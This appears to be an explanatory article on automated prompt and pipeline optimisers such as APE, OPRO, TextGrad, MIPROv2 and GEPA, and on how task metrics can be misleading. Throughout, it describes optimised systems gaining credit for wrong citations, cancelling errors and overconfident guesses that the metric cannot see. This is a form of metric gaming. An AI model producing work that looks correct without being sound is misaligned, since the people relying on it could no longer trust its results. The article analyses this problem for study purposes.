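# Automated optimisation of prompts and LLM pipelines against task metrics: what it achieves and what the metrics miss

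## What is optimised and what the score records

A prompt is the text that steers a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text input. Automated prompt optimisation uses software to write and select prompts. Developers usually write prompts by hand, changing a sentence, running a few cases and keeping the change if the outputs look better. A prompt optimiser automates this loop. It proposes new prompts, tries each on a set of example tasks, scores the outputs with a function called the metric, and keeps the prompts that score best.

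The results depend heavily on the metric. *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial for DSPy, a Python library for building and tuning LLM pipelines, states that "the optimizer selects for what the metric rewards". A quality that the metric leaves out does not directly affect which prompt is chosen. A system can therefore score higher while citing documents it never used or presenting guesses as near-certainties.

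### The editable parts of a system

The simplest target is the prompt for a single model call. Many applications are pipelines, which make several calls and often run searches or other tools between them. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the optimiser of that name, describes a pipeline as a set of modules plus control flow. Each module has a model and a prompt containing instructions and sometimes demonstrations, which are worked input-output examples. The control flow is ordinary code that determines which module runs next and what input it receives. Some methods also adjust the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but a prompt optimiser does not change them.

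One pipeline answers questions that need two rounds of search. After the first round, a module reads a summary of the results and writes a second search query. Its starting prompt was one line that named the input fields and asked for a query. The optimised prompt is about a page of plain English that a developer can read and edit. It includes instructions not to merely rephrase the original question. For example, if the summary has the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the module should search for the region.

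Optimisation can also change the order of calls. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) represents a pipeline as a graph in which each node is an operation (a model call, a retrieval step or a tool) and each edge passes an output from one node to another. Fixed-structure methods edit only the contents of the nodes, such as the prompts. Flexible-structure methods may also add, remove or rewire nodes, for instance by inserting a second call to check the first. Even in a fixed graph, different questions can follow different paths, because the conditions on the edges depend on the input and on intermediate outputs.

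### The optimisation problem

Let *p* stand for all the editable text. Each task *i* has an input *xᵢ* and some marking material *mᵢ*, such as a reference answer, a rubric or a set of tests. The system Φ, running with text *p*, produces an output, and the metric μ turns that output into a number, usually between 0 and 1. The optimiser looks for the text with the highest average score over *N* tasks:

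$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu\big(\Phi_p(x_i),\, m_i\big)$$

Suppose prompt A scores 1, 0, 1, 1 on four tasks and prompt B scores 1, 1, 0, 0. A has the higher mean score, 0.75 to 0.5, although only B solved the second task.

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) explains why the search is hard even though the formula is simple. Any string could go in any slot, and the optimiser has no gradients, the slopes that show a numerical training method which way to move. Developers usually have few example tasks and can make only a small number of model calls. The metric scores only the finished task, so a low score doesn't show which module failed, and the steps in between may be wrong even when the score is high.

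A rollout is one run of the system on one task under one candidate prompt, including the scoring. Agrawal and colleagues define the optimisation problem with a limit on the number of rollouts. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), an audit of several optimisers, uses the same definition for both single prompts and pipelines. Optimisers differ mainly in how they use the rollouts they are allowed.

### Training, validation and test data

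The average above covers only tasks the developer already has, but performance in use depends on future tasks. Agrawal and colleagues therefore define their target as the expected score over a whole distribution of tasks. The two scores can differ greatly. A prompt that only listed the answers to fifty training questions would score perfectly on those questions but wouldn't help with any others.

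Developers divide their examples into training, validation and test sets. The optimiser has full access to the training set, including inputs, reference answers and the transcripts of its own runs. It uses the validation set to choose between candidate prompts. In Agrawal and colleagues' protocol, it may track scores on the validation set but may not look at the content of the tasks. The score worth reporting comes from the held-out test set, which is not used to write or choose prompts.

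The validation score of the selected prompt tends to overstate how well it will do on new tasks, because a prompt chosen for its high score has usually been a little lucky as well as good. This is called selection optimism. For example, if twenty prompts each have a true success rate of 60% and their errors are independent, the highest score among them on fifty validation tasks will usually be 70% or more, even though none of the prompts is better than the others.

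The split between training, validation and test examples varies. The haiku-writing tutorial in DSPy's *Building metrics for evaluation and optimization* uses 600 of its 800 examples for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. For prompt optimisers, DSPy's general guide to optimisation suggests 20% for training and 80% for validation, and notes that this is often the reverse of what is done with neural networks. A plausible reason is that a model can draft an instruction from a handful of examples, but it takes many to tell which of two decent drafts is better.

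Test sets also leak into selection in less obvious ways. For one comparison, Chen kept the protocol of an earlier optimiser, StablePrompt, which reports the best *test* score among the five prompts with the best training scores. Selecting the winner by test score uses the test set as validation data, and Chen acknowledges that the resulting figures are optimistic in absolute terms.

### The common metrics

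DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation* defines a metric as any function that takes a reference record and a system's output and returns true, false or a number. It can also return written feedback, which some optimisers use to draft the next prompt. The library then averages the scores over tasks. Six kinds of metric account for most optimisation targets.

**Exact match** gives 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string, and 0 otherwise. Before comparing them, the usual implementation lowercases both, strips punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces, so "The Eiffel Tower" matches the reference "Eiffel Tower".

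**Token-overlap F1** gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined word count of the answer and the reference. If the answer is "Eiffel Tower in Paris" and the reference is "Eiffel Tower", the score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or about 0.67.

Later datasets took both measures from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a reading-comprehension dataset in which every answer is a segment of the given passage. This restriction made answers easier to mark and makes string comparison reasonable, but the comparison is less reasonable for freely worded answers. *Quasar* (2017) applied the same measures to such answers, and its human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the reference had "zero".

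**Similarity to a reference text** extends the idea to whole sentences and summaries. *LitSeg* (2026) describes one such score, ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order and computes an F1 from its length. The sentence "the bridge never closed in 1968" scores 0.91 against the reference "the bridge closed in 1968", even though it contradicts the reference.

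**Unit tests** run code on prepared inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A leap-year function that checks only for divisibility by four passes on 2023 and 2024, and fails only if the tests include a year such as 1900.

**Format checks** test properties of the output that need no reference answer, such as whether it parses as valid JSON, has the required fields or keeps to a set length. The first metric in DSPy's haiku tutorial returns 0 if the poem contains the name of the season and 1 if it does not, so an empty output would score 1. The tutorial presents this as a deliberately simple start, and a later version of the metric also counts lines and syllables.

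With **LLM judges**, another language model scores the response and might accept "JFK" for "John F. Kennedy". DSPy includes two such metrics, SemanticF1 and CompleteAndGrounded. SemanticF1 uses a model to estimate how much of the response is supported by the reference and how much of the reference the response covers. CompleteAndGrounded also checks coverage of the reference, along with whether the retrieved passages support the response. Both return a graded score during evaluation. During optimisation they convert that score to pass or fail, with a default threshold of 0.66, so a response scoring 0.67 counts as much as a perfect one.

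Exact match, token F1 and ROUGE-L reward surface agreement, meaning that an output matches a reference in wording or final answer. SemanticF1 allows different wording but still compares the output with the reference. Format checks are completion scores, which give credit for a finished, well-formed output regardless of the basis for its content. A judge's score is also a completion score if the instructions ask only whether a response looks thorough and professional. Unit tests are harder to classify. They check what code does, so a program can't pass through phrasing alone, but they still rely on a list of expected results, which a program can produce by unsound methods.

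### Three properties that a right answer does not guarantee

Faithful evidence use requires that the cited sources support the answer and that the answer depends on them. This definition follows *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), which studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and answers from them. In that paper, a citation is faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" with two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's night-life. If a model answers correctly but cites the night-life document, the citation doesn't support the answer. If the model already knew the answer and cited the first document because it happened to agree, the citation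 supports the answer but is still unfaithful, even though the output is identical to that of a model that used the document.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example of this difference. A model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still available.

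Some metrics do check evidence. DSPy has one that passes if any retrieved passage contains the reference answer as a string, which the night-life document would satisfy. The joint exact match metric from *HotpotQA* (2018), a dataset of questions that need several documents, is stricter. It gives a score of 1 only if the answer and the list of supporting facts both match the reference. A score of 1 still doesn't show whether the answer depended on those facts.

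Step validity means that each reasoning step follows from the premises and the steps before it. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ask for steps that are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They treat whether the written steps reflect what the model relied on as a separate question, since a model may faithfully report bad reasoning. Invalid steps can also lead to right answers. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, *x* = 73.

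A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A calibrated system can still be inaccurate, since one that is right only 60% of the time is calibrated if it always reports 60% confidence. A system that is right 95% of the time but reports 70% confidence is more accurate but not calibrated.

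Under plain exact match, guessing always scores better on average than abstaining (declining to answer). An answer of "unknown" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right scores 0.2 on average. Some question sets reduce this incentive by including questions with no answer. In the scoring that *BOS Summary* (2026) follows for one such set, a model must abstain on those questions to get credit. This helps only where the person who wrote the reference also judged the question unanswerable. Some scoring rules reward honest confidence, but they need the confidence as an input.

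### One question, five outputs

In an invented example, the question is "How long after it opened did the Harrow Bridge close?" Document 1 contains "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931." Document 2 contains "Engineers closed the Harrow Bridge in 1968 after they found rust in its cables." The reference answer is "37 years".

| Output | Answer | What comes with the answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
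| A. Sound | 37 years | 1931 from document 1, 1968 from document 2; 1968 − 1931 = 37 | 1 |
| B. Wrong citation | 37 years | Same subtraction, but cites document 2 for both dates | 1 |
| C. Errors that cancel | 37 years | Right dates and citations; "1931 to 1960 is 28 years, 1960 to 1968 is 9 years, total 37" | 1 |
| D. Confident guess | 37 years | No steps, no citations; "99% confident" | 1 |
| E. Different wording | thirty-seven years | Same dates, citations and subtraction as A | 0 |

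The average is 0.8. A marker who wanted sound answers would pass A and E and fail the rest, for an average of 0.4.

B, C and D earn false credit if the score is taken as a sign of sound work. The source code of DSPy's *answer_exact_match* shows that the function compares only the answer field with the reference, so citations, steps and stated confidence don't affect the score. In B, document 2 has no opening date. In C, the first interval is 29 years, not 28, and the second is 8, not 9. The final sum, 28 + 9 = 37, follows from the two lines above it, and annotators differ in how they treat such a step. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for faulty reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, but traces the fault back to its origin.

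For D, a single right answer at 99% confidence does not prove bad calibration. Bad calibration would show up over many questions, for example if the system guessed this way a hundred times, claiming 99% confidence each time, and was right on thirty.

E is correct but scored as wrong, and token F1 only partly fixes this. With the hyphen stripped, "thirtyseven years" shares one of its two words with the reference and scores 0.5, but the wrong answer "27 years" also scores 0.5. An LLM judge would probably accept E, but if it is given only the answer and the reference, it will also pass B, C and D. An optimiser could also fix E by adding "write numbers as digits" to the prompt. This would raise the score from 0.8 to 1.0 without changing how well the system finds or combines facts, though the instruction might still be useful if another program has to read the answers.

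Faulty work that scores well can also end up in the prompt. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe a standard way to produce demonstrations, in which the optimiser runs the system on training tasks, keeps the runs whose score reaches a threshold, and treats every module's input and output in those runs as a correct worked example. Output C gets full marks under exact match, so it passes any threshold, and its faulty arithmetic can enter the prompt as an example for later answers to follow.

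## How the search methods work

Prompt optimisers share one loop, which in outline looks like this:

```
pool = [starting prompt]
while rollouts remain:
    candidates = propose(pool, feedback)
    outputs = run(candidates, tasks)
    scores, feedback = score(outputs, references)
    pool = keep(pool + candidates, scores)
return the best-scoring candidate in the pool
```

The methods differ most in the `propose` step. Usually one LLM, the proposer, writes the candidates, and the task model, which may be the same LLM, uses them to do the tasks. Some proposers receive only a few example tasks, while others receive a full transcript of each run with written comments.

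Errors in the metric arise in `score` and affect the final prompt through both `keep` and `propose`. `keep` can retain a bad candidate that was scored too high or discard a good one that was scored too low. In `propose`, the LLM uses scores, comments or saved outputs as evidence of what works, so a mistake in them can affect the wording of the next prompt.

### Generating and ranking instructions

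The simplest method generates a batch of instructions and ranks them. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced a version called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE shows the proposer a few input-output pairs and asks what instruction would turn those inputs into those outputs. Most LLMs write from left to right, so the template has to end where the instruction should go. APE can also use models trained to fill gaps, which let the instruction go anywhere in the template.

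APE then scores each instruction in one of two ways. Execution accuracy is exact match on most tasks, with allowances on a few where, for example, the order of a list doesn't matter. The alternative is the log probability of the reference answer *A*, given the instruction *ρ* and the question *Q*:

$$f(\rho, Q, A) = \log P(A \mid [\rho; Q])$$

Scoring instructions by the probability the model assigns to the right answer separates weak instructions that would have the same execution accuracy. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 2% with one instruction and 0.1% with another, the first scores higher, although the model would nearly always answer wrongly with either.

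To save rollouts, APE tests all the instructions on a small random subset of the training examples and drops the low scorers. It repeats this with fresh examples until only a few instructions are left, then runs those on the whole training set. APE can also use an LLM to write variations on the best instructions. Zhou and colleagues found that the top instruction tended to stay the same when they did this, so their default version leaves this step out.

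In that default version, the metric affects which instruction wins but not how the proposer words the candidates. A wrong reference answer can affect both, because the proposer infers the instruction from the example pairs. The early cuts are also a weak point, because an instruction that loses marks on a small subset for writing "thirty-seven" instead of "37" is not tested again. Log-probability scoring measures how likely the reference answer is without generating a response, so it can't check reasoning steps or citations.

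*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), which gives the proposer a history of the search. Its "meta-prompt" contains the 20 best instructions so far with their training accuracies, three example questions, and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. At each step, the proposer writes eight instructions, and OPRO scores them and updates the top 20. The search runs for 200 steps by default. The meta-prompt lists the old instructions from worst to best, which worked better than the reverse order, perhaps because LLMs tend to imitate whatever is nearest the end of a prompt.

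One run on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths word problems, began with "Let's solve the problem", at 60.5% training accuracy, and reached "Let's do the math!", at 78.2%, by the sixth step. When Yang and colleagues instead asked for 50 instructions in one batch, with only the starting instruction as history, none of them beat the starting instruction. They generate several instructions per step because small changes in wording can have large effects. On the GSM8K test set, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored 49.4%.

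OPRO's proposer sees the scores of earlier instructions but no explanation for them. Yang and colleagues tried also showing it questions that earlier instructions had got wrong, and the results were similar. Every instruction is scored on the same small sample (about 260 questions for GSM8K), so one that happens to suit those questions keeps its high score and stays in the meta-prompt as an example for later proposals.

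By default, OPRO sets aside no validation data, and training accuracy was often 5% to 20% higher than test accuracy. Yang and colleagues argue that this matters less if all the candidates overfit by similar amounts, because their ranking then stays the same. When they did add a validation set, accuracy on it rose and fell with training accuracy. That supports using training accuracy to choose between prompts, but not to predict how well the chosen prompt will do on new data.

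### Written criticism as a "gradient"

A low score does not reveal why a prompt failed, so in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) had an LLM write down possible reasons. Their method, ProTeGi, borrows its vocabulary from neural network training, but its "gradient" is a written criticism. Testing whether the analogy explains the gains would require experiments that change the criticism and measure the effect.

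ProTeGi runs a prompt on 64 training examples and collects those where the output differs from the label. It gives an LLM four of these errors at a time and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. Another call rewrites the prompt to address each reason, and a third produces two paraphrases of each rewrite. One group of four errors therefore yields twelve new prompts. ProTeGi samples eight of the new prompts from each parent, scores them, and carries the best four overall into the next round. Keeping several candidates at each round is called beam search.

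Testing every candidate on every example would be expensive, so ProTeGi treats selection as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. One of the rules that Pryzant and colleagues tried, the upper confidence bound, next tests the prompt *p* with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

Here *Q(p)* is the prompt's estimated score, *N(p)* is the number of examples it has run on, *t* is the number of tests made so far, and *c* sets the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose one prompt has scored 0.70 on 40 examples and another has scored 0.65 on 5. With *c* = 2, the value Pryzant and colleagues used, and *t* = 45, the formula gives about 1.32 for the first prompt and 2.40 for the second. The rule selects the second prompt for the next test because its score is still very uncertain.

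The criticism can be wrong. One task was to detect jailbreak attacks, which are attempts to get an AI system to break its own rules. A message asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project". The label was "yes", but the task model answered "no". The criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, and the rewritten prompt asked whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. Only the scoring step can keep such a rewrite out of the next round.

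ProTeGi counts any mismatch with the label as an error. If the label is wrong, the LLM critic has to invent reasons for a fault that the prompt doesn't have. The critic never receives outputs that match the label. In the Harrow Bridge example, it would receive only "thirty-seven years" under exact match, so it would not examine the wrong citation, the cancelling arithmetic errors or the unsupported 99% confidence.

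Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended written criticism to pipelines with several steps. In the simplest case, a prompt *p* leads to an output *y*, and an evaluation *E* comments on that output. TextGrad then works backwards with three LLM calls:

1. **Criticism.** From the output and its evaluation, an LLM writes how the output should improve.
2. **Attribution.** From the prompt, the output and that criticism, an LLM writes how the prompt should change.
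3. **Rewrite.** From the prompt and the comments on it, an LLM writes a new prompt.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write the calls in the notation of calculus:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}(y, E), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial p} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\!\left(p, y, \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\right), \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \text{TGD.step}\!\left(p, \frac{\partial E}{\partial p}\right)$$

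Each ∂ expression stands for a piece of text, not a derivative, and TGD ("textual gradient descent") is the rewriting call. In a larger pipeline, one intermediate output may feed several later steps. TextGrad collects the comments from all those steps before it revises anything upstream, which takes at most one extra LLM call for each connection in the graph.

For prompt optimisation, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-3.5 do the tasks and GPT-4o write comments. In each of twelve iterations, they ran three training examples and joined the comments. A new prompt replaced the old one only if it scored better on a validation set.

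A quirk of the metric can affect all three calls. When exact match marks "thirty-seven years" as wrong, the criticism is that the answer should use digits, the attribution is that the prompt doesn't specify a number format, and the rewrite adds one to the prompt.

TextGrad's evaluation doesn't always use a reference answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used the method to revise individual answers to science questions, where an LLM evaluated each answer by looking for reasons it might be wrong. If that LLM objects to a correct step, later calls build on the objection. *TextualVerifier* (2025) identifies the lack of a check against such errors as a gap in TextGrad. To add one, it splits the reasoning into steps, generates variants and takes a majority vote. Voting can remove occasional slips but not a mistake that most of the variants share.

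### Demonstrations from successful runs

Better demonstrations can also improve a prompt. They are hard to collect for a pipeline because datasets usually give the final answer but not what each module should have produced. *DSPy* (2023) introduced a library in which developers declare the modules, while optimisers called "teleprompters" handle the prompts. One of their techniques, bootstrapping, saves runs that pass the metric and uses them as demonstrations.

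The optimiser still has to select which saved runs to use. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a DSPy optimiser, BootstrappedFewShotRandomSearch, for comparison. It collects passing runs, including the written reasoning, and searches randomly over sets of up to eight runs. They ran it with ten candidate versions of the program.

The search therefore uses the metric twice, first to admit runs as demonstrations and then to choose between sets of them. If one in ten passing runs reached the right answer through an invalid step, a random set of eight would have about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of containing at least one such run. The second stage would remove that run only if it lowered the score. Finding the actual rate of invalid steps in passing runs requires auditing their reasoning.

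MIPROv2 chooses instructions and demonstrations together. It is a successor to MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced for pipelines with several modules. For each module, MIPROv2 bootstraps several sets of demonstrations and has an LLM propose several instructions, using information about the program and the data. It then searches for the combination that makes the whole pipeline score best.

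The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of modules. In Agrawal and colleagues' setup, MIPROv2 prepared 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each module. If any instruction can go with any set, one module has 324 combinations and four modules have about 11 billion. MIPROv2 used 6,926 rollouts to optimise their four-module pipeline for HoVer, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia.

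MIPROv2 uses Bayesian optimisation to decide which combinations are worth trying. It starts with no preference between the options, and each new score updates an estimate of which ones tend to do well. The particular method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts past trials into a better and a worse group and favours options that are more common in the better one. Writing *l(o)* for the frequency of option *o* among the better trials and *g(o)* for its frequency among the rest, it looks for a high value of

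$$\frac{l(o)}{g(o)}$$

If an instruction appears in 6 of the 10 best trials and in 4 of the other 40, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, so the search will try that instruction more often. The real estimator smooths these frequencies so that an option with few trials can still be chosen.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues score combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small batches of tasks, which saves rollouts but makes each score noisier. Averaging over many trials reduces the noise but does not correct a consistent fault in the metric. If answers written in digits always score higher than the same answers in words, the estimator will learn to favour combinations that produce digits.

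### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), developed by Agrawal and colleagues, combines written feedback with a pool of varied candidates. It starts with the unoptimised system, scores it on every validation task, and then repeats the following steps.

1. **Sample a parent.** GEPA draws one candidate from the Pareto set, which contains candidates that are best on at least one validation task. Candidates that lead on more tasks are more likely to be drawn. False credit on a validation task therefore gives a weak candidate more chances to be a parent.
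2. **Run a minibatch.** The parent does three training tasks, and GEPA records the inputs, outputs and reasoning of the module it is about to edit. It picks the modules in rotation.
3. **Collect scores and comments.** A feedback function returns the metric's score with a written explanation. For HotpotQA, this lists the relevant documents that the pipeline still has to retrieve at each stage. For code, it may include compiler errors. Wrong references or rubrics produce wrong comments as well as wrong scores.
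4. **Reflect and rewrite.** An LLM receives the module's current prompt, the records of the runs, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt for that one module. Its instructions are to include niche facts about the task and any strategy that seems to generalise. A false statement in the feedback could therefore enter the prompt as a fact.
5. **Accept or reject.** The changed system repeats the same three tasks, and GEPA discards it unless the average score rises. A rewrite that only corrects a citation will fail this test if citations don't affect the score, even if the written comments asked for the correction.
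6. **Update the Pareto set.** GEPA runs an accepted candidate on the whole validation set and records its score on each task. Any false credit at this point affects later draws of parents.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set. Like any winning validation score, this average tends to be too high because of selection optimism.

Three tasks are a weak test of a rewrite. If a rewrite makes no difference and every run has an independent 50% chance of success, the new version will still beat the old one about 34% of the time. The full validation run gives a better estimate but needs more rollouts, and Agrawal and colleagues report that validation used most of GEPA's rollouts.

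The Pareto set is easiest to see in an example. Here are invented scores for three candidates on four validation tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | In the Pareto set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.60 | Yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | No |

A has the best average, but GEPA also keeps B because B is best on task 4. C has the same average as B and ties with A on task 1, but GEPA excludes C because A dominates it, meaning that A is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. A then leads on three tasks and B on one, so GEPA draws A as the next parent with 75% probability and B with 25%. If the search stopped here, it would return A.

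The optimiser keeps B because B may contain a useful instruction that A lacks. An optimiser that always edits the candidate with the best average score can get stuck. Agrawal and colleagues show a run in which that strategy found one improvement and then used the rest of its budget without finding another.

Keeping the winner on each task also makes GEPA more sensitive to scoring errors on single tasks. Suppose B's 0.9 on task 4 came from a lucky guess, and accurate marking would have given it 0.2. B's average would fall to about 0.43 and A would dominate it. With the false score, B becomes the parent of about a quarter of the next candidates. Choosing the final candidate by average gives some protection, because one false score has less effect on an average. But if B's descendants guess on many tasks and the metric gives them credit, their averages will rise too.

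GEPA can also merge two candidates from the Pareto set. They must share an ancestor, neither may descend from the other, and each must score at least as well as that ancestor overall. They must also have improved different modules, so if one has a new search prompt and the other has a new answering prompt, the merged system takes both. If both candidates changed the same module, GEPA takes the prompt from the candidate with the higher overall score, even if that candidate's advantage came from another module or from false credit. Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges in a run.

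### Searching over program structure

The methods above leave the order of calls unchanged. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) proposes searching for the whole design of an agent, a system that plans, uses tools and works through several steps. It divides this problem, abbreviated as ADAS, into a search space of possible agents, an algorithm for exploring that space, and an evaluation function that scores each agent.

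The ADAS method, meta agent search, searches over possible agents written in code. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes the process. The search starts with an archive of existing agents and their scores. In each round, an LLM called the "meta agent" receives a selection from the archive and writes a new agent, revising and debugging the code as needed. The search then evaluates the new agent on training examples and adds it to the archive with its score.

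This loop adds every new agent to the archive, whether or not it beats the earlier ones. The scores still influence the search because the meta agent receives them alongside the code. If an agent scores well because its last step reformats answers to suit the metric, the meta agent may copy that step. The search edits code, so it can add whole steps like this one as well as reword prompts.

*AFlow* (2024) searches a tree in which each node is a complete workflow and its children are edited versions of it. It uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses the next branch to explore based on the results of earlier trials. AFlow first evaluates a blank template on the validation set. In each round it selects a workflow, has an LLM modify it, tests the result and records the effect of the change. When the search returns to a workflow, the LLM can use the record of which edits helped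 or failed. AFlow can also restart from the blank template in any round, which keeps it from depending too much on one early success.

The LLM doesn't have to write everything from scratch, because AFlow provides ready-made operators for common patterns, such as combining several answers (Ensemble), checking an answer (Review) and correcting it (Revise) (*A²Flow*, 2025). The search chooses among prompts, connections and operators, and produces an ordinary program. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) ran AFlow for 20 rounds with five validation rounds. The search cost about $44 and produced a Python script that generated an initial answer, refined it in a second call, and verified in a third that it used the essential tools.

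Such edits often change several things at once. If one edit adds a checking step and also rewrites the answering prompt, a higher score doesn't show which change helped. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that AFlow works on a single level, and proposes searching over structure separately from content.

The bookkeeping of a tree search can spread a scoring error beyond the workflow that caused it. *FlowScout* (2026), a later system that edits graphs of LLM and tool calls, stores three numbers for each workflow *m*: the visit count *C*, the total reward *W* and the mean reward

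$$Q^m = \frac{W^m}{C^m}$$

After each test, FlowScout passes the new workflow's reward back up the branch that led to it. If a parent workflow has received rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and a new child correctly scores 0.4, the parent's mean becomes 0.50. If the metric wrongly gives the child 1.0, the parent's mean becomes 0.70, and the search is more likely to return to that branch.

FlowScout also collects written feedback about failures during each run, which can help repair a broken workflow. If the workflow called the wrong tool, the next edit may insert or refine a tool call. If the arguments were invalid, the edit may revise the prompt that generates them. A workflow that calls the right tool but doesn't use the result would produce no such failure message, so the search would not detect the problem unless it lowered the workflow's score on the metric.

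## Benchmark gains reported by the methods' developers

The earliest results are for single prompts. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues found that APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on each of 24 simple language tasks. A year later Yang and colleagues reported that OPRO's best prompts beat human-written ones by up to 8% on GSM8K. Optimisers that handle whole pipelines have largely replaced both, though *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) still lists OPRO as a way to tune individual prompts inside a larger system.

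In early 2025, *LangProBe* (Tan, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 2,000 combinations of task, pipeline, optimiser and model. DSPy's random search over demonstrations was still a strong method for pipelines, though MIPRO did best on average. An overlapping team released GEPA five months later, and several developers of newer optimisers now use it as their main baseline.

### GEPA's tasks and scores

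Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA with two models from spring 2025, the small open-weight Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4.1 Mini. The July 2025 version of their paper covers four tasks, and the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 adds two sets of maths problems.

| Task | What the score records | Training / validation / test examples |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Exact match between the final answer and the reference | 150 / 300 / 300 |
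| IFBench | Whether the response obeys stated constraints, such as using a word three times | 150 / 300 / 294 |
| HoVer | Whether the searches find all the relevant Wikipedia articles | 150 / 300 / 300 |
| PUPA | Response quality combined with how little personal information reaches an untrusted model | 111 / 111 / 221 |
| AIME 2025 | Whether the final answer to a competition maths problem is right | 45 / 45 / 30, with five attempts at each test problem |
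| LiveBench-Math | Whether the answer to a maths question is right | 368 questions in three equal parts |

The HoVer score counts only the articles found, so a system can get full marks without deciding whether the claim is true. IFBench is the hardest test of generalisation, because its test set contains 58 kinds of constraint that do not appear in the training or validation data.

GEPA's two main competitors were MIPROv2 and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that has a model attempt each training task several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. It needs access to the weights, so Agrawal and colleagues could run it only on Qwen3 8B. These are the test scores on the four original tasks, in per cent:

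| Task | Model | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3 8B | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.0 | 58.0 | – | 69.0 |
| IFBench | Qwen3 8B | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 47.8 | 49.2 | – | 52.7 |
| HoVer | Qwen3 8B | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| HoVer | GPT-4.1 Mini | 46.3 | 48.3 | – | 51.7 |
| PUPA | Qwen3 8B | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
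| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.6 | 83.4 | – | 94.5 |

GEPA has the highest score in every row, but its gains vary a lot. On HotpotQA, it added 31 points to GPT-4.1 Mini's unoptimised score. On IFBench with Qwen3 8B, it added less than 2 points, while MIPROv2 and GRPO both scored slightly below the unoptimised baseline.

GEPA's optimised prompts were also cheaper to run, because they contain instructions without demonstrations and were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. Earlier work had favoured demonstrations. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, for instance, found that the choice of demonstrations was one of the settings that mattered on HoVer. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change mainly to newer models, which are better at following instructions and diagnosing their own failures.

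### Where the headline figures come from

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is 10 points in the July 2025 abstract and 6 in the ICLR 2026 abstract. The difference comes from the two added maths tasks. GEPA leads GRPO by an average of 10.1 points on the four tasks in the table, so an average of 6 over all six tasks means that GEPA scored two or three points below GRPO when the two maths tasks are averaged. Its largest lead, 19 points, is on HotpotQA.

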